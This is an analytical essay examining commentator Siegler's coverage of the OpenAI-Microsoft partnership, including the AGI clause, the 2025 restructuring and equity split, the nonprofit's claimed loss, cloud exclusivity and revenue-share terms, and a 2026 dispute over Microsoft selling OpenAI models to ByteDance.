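Siegler liked the panel better than the old arrangement, which he called "a huge conflict of interest" because OpenAI's own board made the decision. But he asked who would sit on the panel, and how it could define AGI when nobody else could, including the two companies. Their announcement did not name any members.

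His objection is a good one, but the panel had a narrower job than he suggested, which was to decide whether a system met the contract's definition of AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, though they didn't publish it. If it still included the $100 billion, the AI experts would have been judging a profit forecast. If it relied on outperforming humans at most valuable work, they would have had to decide which work counted. Arbitrators rule on vague contract terms all the time, so the panel could probably have reached a verdict, though getting the losing side to accept it might have been harder.

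### A date instead of a declaration

The panel never had to try. On 27 April 2026, two months after saying that nothing had changed, the companies announced another agreement. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Microsoft would keep "a license to OpenAI IP for models and products through 2032", but that the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement, which Microsoft also published, did not mention AGI.

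Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Siegler agreed, and thought OpenAI had given up the clause in return for the freedom to sell its models through Amazon's cloud.

They are probably right, but the words Willison relied on are about the revenue share, not the licence. The companies did not mention the panel or the research rights, which under the October terms could have ended early if the panel verified AGI. The companies may have dropped that term too, or a small part of the clause may survive until 2030.

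Siegler suggested that the change could mean either that the companies doubted AGI would arrive by 2032 or that AGI "really no longer matters – at least for business purposes". The first reading is weak, because if Microsoft expected AGI in 2029, it would also want a licence that ran through 2032 whatever happened. The second is more convincing, if it means that the companies no longer wanted so much money to depend on whether AGI had arrived. They said the new agreement offered "greater predictability". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a disputed declaration of AGI would have been an awkward risk to explain to investors.

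By then, the clause had mostly lost its original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of commercial licences. Since October 2025, Microsoft's licence has explicitly covered models developed after AGI. OpenAI's current *Our structure* web page no longer lists any such exclusion, and the company relies on the nonprofit's control of the business to protect its mission.

That control comes with a legal duty. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the restructuring, obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

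This is stronger than the clause in one way, because it applies now and does not depend on anyone declaring AGI. But it doesn't settle who may own or profit from AGI, which the clause did. The directors could still hold back a system on safety grounds, but if they judged an AGI safe to release before the end of 2032, Microsoft would have a licence to it.

Siegler's post on the April deal is almost entirely about the business trade. He also noted that Musk's trial against OpenAI and Microsoft had begun the same day and wondered whether "the AGI bit" would come up.

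## Who gained from the new deals of 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a company with ordinary shares, and in June 2025 the two were still far from agreement. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives had discussed a "nuclear option" of asking federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations, and perhaps running a public campaign against Microsoft. The threat was credible because the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft the year before.

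The companies were also fighting over Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI wanted to buy for $3 billion. Their contract gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft sold a rival coding product, GitHub Copilot. OpenAI didn't want Windsurf's technology to reach Microsoft that way. (The purchase later fell through.)

Siegler took the antitrust talk as a bargaining move, and Microsoft's reported readiness to walk away was another. Microsoft's threat was probably the stronger one, because it could accept the existing contract, which would bring it revenue until 2030, while OpenAI needed to change it. If OpenAI failed to convert by the end of the year, SoftBank had the right to withhold the rest of its share of a $40 billion investment round. Siegler doubted that it would, because the round let SoftBank invest at a $300 billion valuation while it was buying existing stakes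 at a $500 billion valuation.

OpenAI made no public complaint, and the companies signed a preliminary agreement in September. That fits Siegler's reading, but it would also have happened if OpenAI had been serious and Microsoft had given in.

### A third of the company

Microsoft was entitled to about 49% of OpenAI's profits once it had recovered its investment, and the hardest question was how many shares it should get in exchange for that right. Siegler had argued since October 2024 that it could not get 49% of the shares, because OpenAI would never agree and regulators would notice that Microsoft was a point or two short of a majority. He called 49% "a wink-wink minority share". He guessed 33% for Microsoft and 25% for the nonprofit, based on what he thought both sides could accept rather than on a calculation from the contract.

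In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5%. These figures imply that OpenAI was worth $500 billion and that new investors had diluted Microsoft's stake by about 17%. On paper, Microsoft's stake was worth roughly ten times the $13 billion it had committed. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26%.

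Siegler called his guess "spot-on". That is fair for the guess he made in 2024, before most of the dilution, but less so for the version he published in September 2025, which put Microsoft's stake at 33% and SoftBank's at 12%. SoftBank's investment had helped dilute Microsoft, so by then he should have guessed lower for Microsoft.

Siegler's reasoning that Microsoft shouldn't want a larger stake also leaves out the Journal's report that Microsoft was asking for more than OpenAI would give. The 33% was OpenAI's target for Microsoft's stake. In *Not a Normal Company*, from May 2025, Siegler had mentioned reports that Microsoft might accept less equity in return for access to OpenAI's technology after 2030. That is close to what happened, since Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032. OpenAI seems to have got the equity terms it wanted by giving Microsoft longer access to its technology.

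### What the nonprofit gave up

Siegler treated the conversion mainly as a financing problem. OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors could now buy "actual equity" instead of "the nebulous promise of future profits". He described the publicity about the nonprofit's stake, which OpenAI had valued at more than $100 billion in September, as "clearly PR" aimed at the state attorneys general. But he thought the claim that the nonprofit would be the best-funded ever was "probably not wrong".

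Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes the main objection. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the ceiling on investors' profits. Greg Brockman had promised that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. Now the nonprofit has 26%, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

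The size of the nonprofit's loss depends on what OpenAI is worth. Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would have let investors collect about $272 billion. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had $228 billion under the old caps. It received $130 billion, so it lost about $100 billion. At $1 trillion, the loss is about $470 billion. These sums probably understate the loss, because the nonprofit's old claim was worth most in the unlikely cases where OpenAI becomes enormous. But Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and higher caps would have left the nonprofit with less to lose. His $250 billion estimate of the loss is plausible, but only if OpenAI is worth well over $500 billion.

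Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the deal by saying that the nonprofit's stake will grow as the company succeeds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is true, but the old claim would have grown too, and faster once investors had reached their caps.

Siegler's writing supports a better answer, which is that a smaller share of a well-funded company might be worth more to the nonprofit than most of a company that had run out of money. In September 2025 he argued that OpenAI would probably have to go public to pay for its plans, and that "the only path to go public" was to leave its nonprofit status behind. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might refuse a cap, but he objects that OpenAI also lifted the caps on money it had already received, including Microsoft's, and got nothing for it. He thinks the threat of refunds was absurd, since investors who had bought in when OpenAI was valued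 at under $200 billion would hardly want their money back when it was valued at $500 billion. Siegler had said much the same about SoftBank.

Microsoft's veto is a more convincing reason for lifting the old caps. Siegler wrote that Microsoft held "the sign-off sword", and it had little reason to approve a conversion that left its returns capped. That explains why the nonprofit gave up so much, but it doesn't show that the terms were fair. Much of what Mowshowitz counts as the nonprofit's loss is what Siegler counted as Microsoft's potential gain when he wrote that AGI could make OpenAI worth trillions.

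Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft got extra shares so that it would own slightly more than the nonprofit. He reasoned that Microsoft's 32.5% should have fallen to 24% when the nonprofit received 26%, but Microsoft had 27%. This looks like a misreading, because the companies said that the 32.5% excluded the recent funding rounds but did not say that it excluded the nonprofit's stake. He was happier about control, and thought the safety powers the nonprofit kept, if they last, could matter more than its share of the profits.

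### Cloud rights and revenue

The two companies changed the commercial terms in October 2025 and again six months later.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's models through an API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI, spread over a longer period | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
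| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |

In October OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Siegler thought this was a good trade for OpenAI. "What's $250B more in commits when trillions are being thrown out there?" he asked, calling it a small price to pay "in theoretical money". Six days later OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon.

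The money has turned out to be less theoretical than he suggested. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. In the next quarter alone it took in $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue. Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. These totals include OpenAI's revenue share as well as its Azure bills, and Microsoft has to build and run expensive data centres to earn them. Its annual accounts also showed $6 billion still due from OpenAI.

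Siegler called keeping the revenue share a win for Microsoft, and thought the longer payment period was meant to ease the burden on OpenAI. He noticed that the exception for national security customers specifically covered API access, which he thought Microsoft was "protecting most dearly". The analyst Kerravala called the loss of cloud exclusivity a "major concession" by Microsoft, but told Nolan that what it got in return was worth more.

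Siegler expected new tensions "around the margins" of these terms, and they came within four months. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows Microsoft for its business customers, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would also become the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents.

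The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that nothing in their agreement had changed. They wrote that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without any memory of earlier ones. But the October announcement had said only that Microsoft kept API exclusivity, without using the word "stateless". The narrower wording left room for Amazon to sell agents that keep a memory of their work. By March, Microsoft was threatening to sue, but it never did.

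### The April 2026 terms

Siegler saw at once that the April agreement was about Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, welcomed the news on social media that morning, and AWS had an event in San Francisco the next day. Siegler thought OpenAI had been losing business to Anthropic, whose models were already available on several clouds. Microsoft could give way because it owned part of OpenAI and would rather own its percentage "of a larger number".

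Siegler was less reliable on the details. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that new products would reach Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Siegler focused on the "and". Read literally, it means that OpenAI can launch a product elsewhere first only if Azure can't run it and Microsoft also chooses not to support it. He called this "a right of first refusal of sorts".

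That goes too far, because the condition only affects which cloud gets a product first, and the next sentence allows OpenAI to sell everything on any cloud. Microsoft has a head start of unknown length but cannot keep a product off Amazon permanently. Siegler's forecast that models would appear on Azure and then spread to other clouds fits the text better than his label. The "and" may also just be a drafting mistake for "or", since a company that cannot do something has little choice about whether to do it.

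Siegler also wrote that OpenAI would keep paying 20% on "services hosted on Azure". The announcement doesn't limit the payments to Azure, and in February the companies said the revenue share had "always included" OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If that still holds, Microsoft earns something when Amazon sells OpenAI's models, which helps to explain why it agreed. His claim that the payments would end a couple of years earlier than before is doubtful, because the October terms tied them to AGI and set no final year.

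The press confirmed the 20% share but not the size of the cap, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* described as unspecified. Siegler thought the change was a "smaller win" for OpenAI, which had wanted a lower percentage. The previous September, The Information had reported that the rate might fall to around 8% by 2030. But the cap may be worth a great deal to OpenAI. The Information later put OpenAI's savings from its latest deal with Microsoft at $97 billion through 2030, equal to a 20% share of $485 billion in sales. The savings will be smaller if OpenAI grows more slowly than it hopes. Microsoft also benefits, because it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. On the day of the deal, The Information ran a column calling Microsoft the winner.

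### What Microsoft still owns

In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, written after the February investment, Siegler estimated how much of the leading AI companies large technology companies own. For OpenAI he got 46%: Microsoft 23%, SoftBank 13%, Amazon 6% and Nvidia 4%. For Anthropic, the maker of Claude, he got about 37%, mostly Amazon and Google. He sees these stakes as hedges that let the technology companies gain whether or not their own AI work succeeds.

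The 46% includes SoftBank, which is mainly an investor. Without SoftBank the figure is 33%, and most of that is Microsoft's. Siegler also added together each company's percentage stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which put Amazon first with 26% and Microsoft second with 24.3%. But a 1% stake in OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as a 1% stake in Anthropic at the time. At the valuations he used, $850 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic, Microsoft's stakes come to about $200 billion and Amazon's to about $127 billion, even if Amazon invests the full $50 billion.

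Siegler's estimate of 23% for Microsoft's stake may be too low. By April he had raised it to perhaps 25%, and Microsoft's annual report a few months later still gave 27%. Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* describes a reconstructed list of shareholders that puts the stake at 26.79%, worth $228 billion, though this is a weak source. Timing might explain the gap, since Siegler counted all the money investors had promised, including $35 billion from Amazon that depended on conditions OpenAI had yet to meet.

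Microsoft will find it easier to sell its shares once OpenAI is public, but the expected date keeps getting later. After the October deal, Siegler wrote that a public offering was "back on the menu". *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman ruled out 2026, but the reason he gave was that more work was needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Both reasons could be true. OpenAI has meanwhile raised more than $100 billion privately, so its need to go public was less urgent than Siegler had thought, though the conversion probably made that money easier to raise.

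### A dispute over China

Siegler predicted that the April terms would cause trouble when OpenAI built something with Amazon or Google that Azure could not run, perhaps because it needed their chips. But the next public quarrel was about Microsoft's customers. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft sells the same models through Azure without the same restrictions. By June 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on course to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*).

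In November, Microsoft and ByteDance were in advanced talks to add about $500 million, and OpenAI was angry, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models, though nobody in the report accused ByteDance of this. Within a day, American lawmakers had asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

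The April agreement let OpenAI sell its models on any cloud, but it apparently did not let OpenAI choose Microsoft's customers. Because Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI, OpenAI may earn nothing directly from Microsoft's sales to ByteDance, while it bears the risk that another Chinese customer copies its models.
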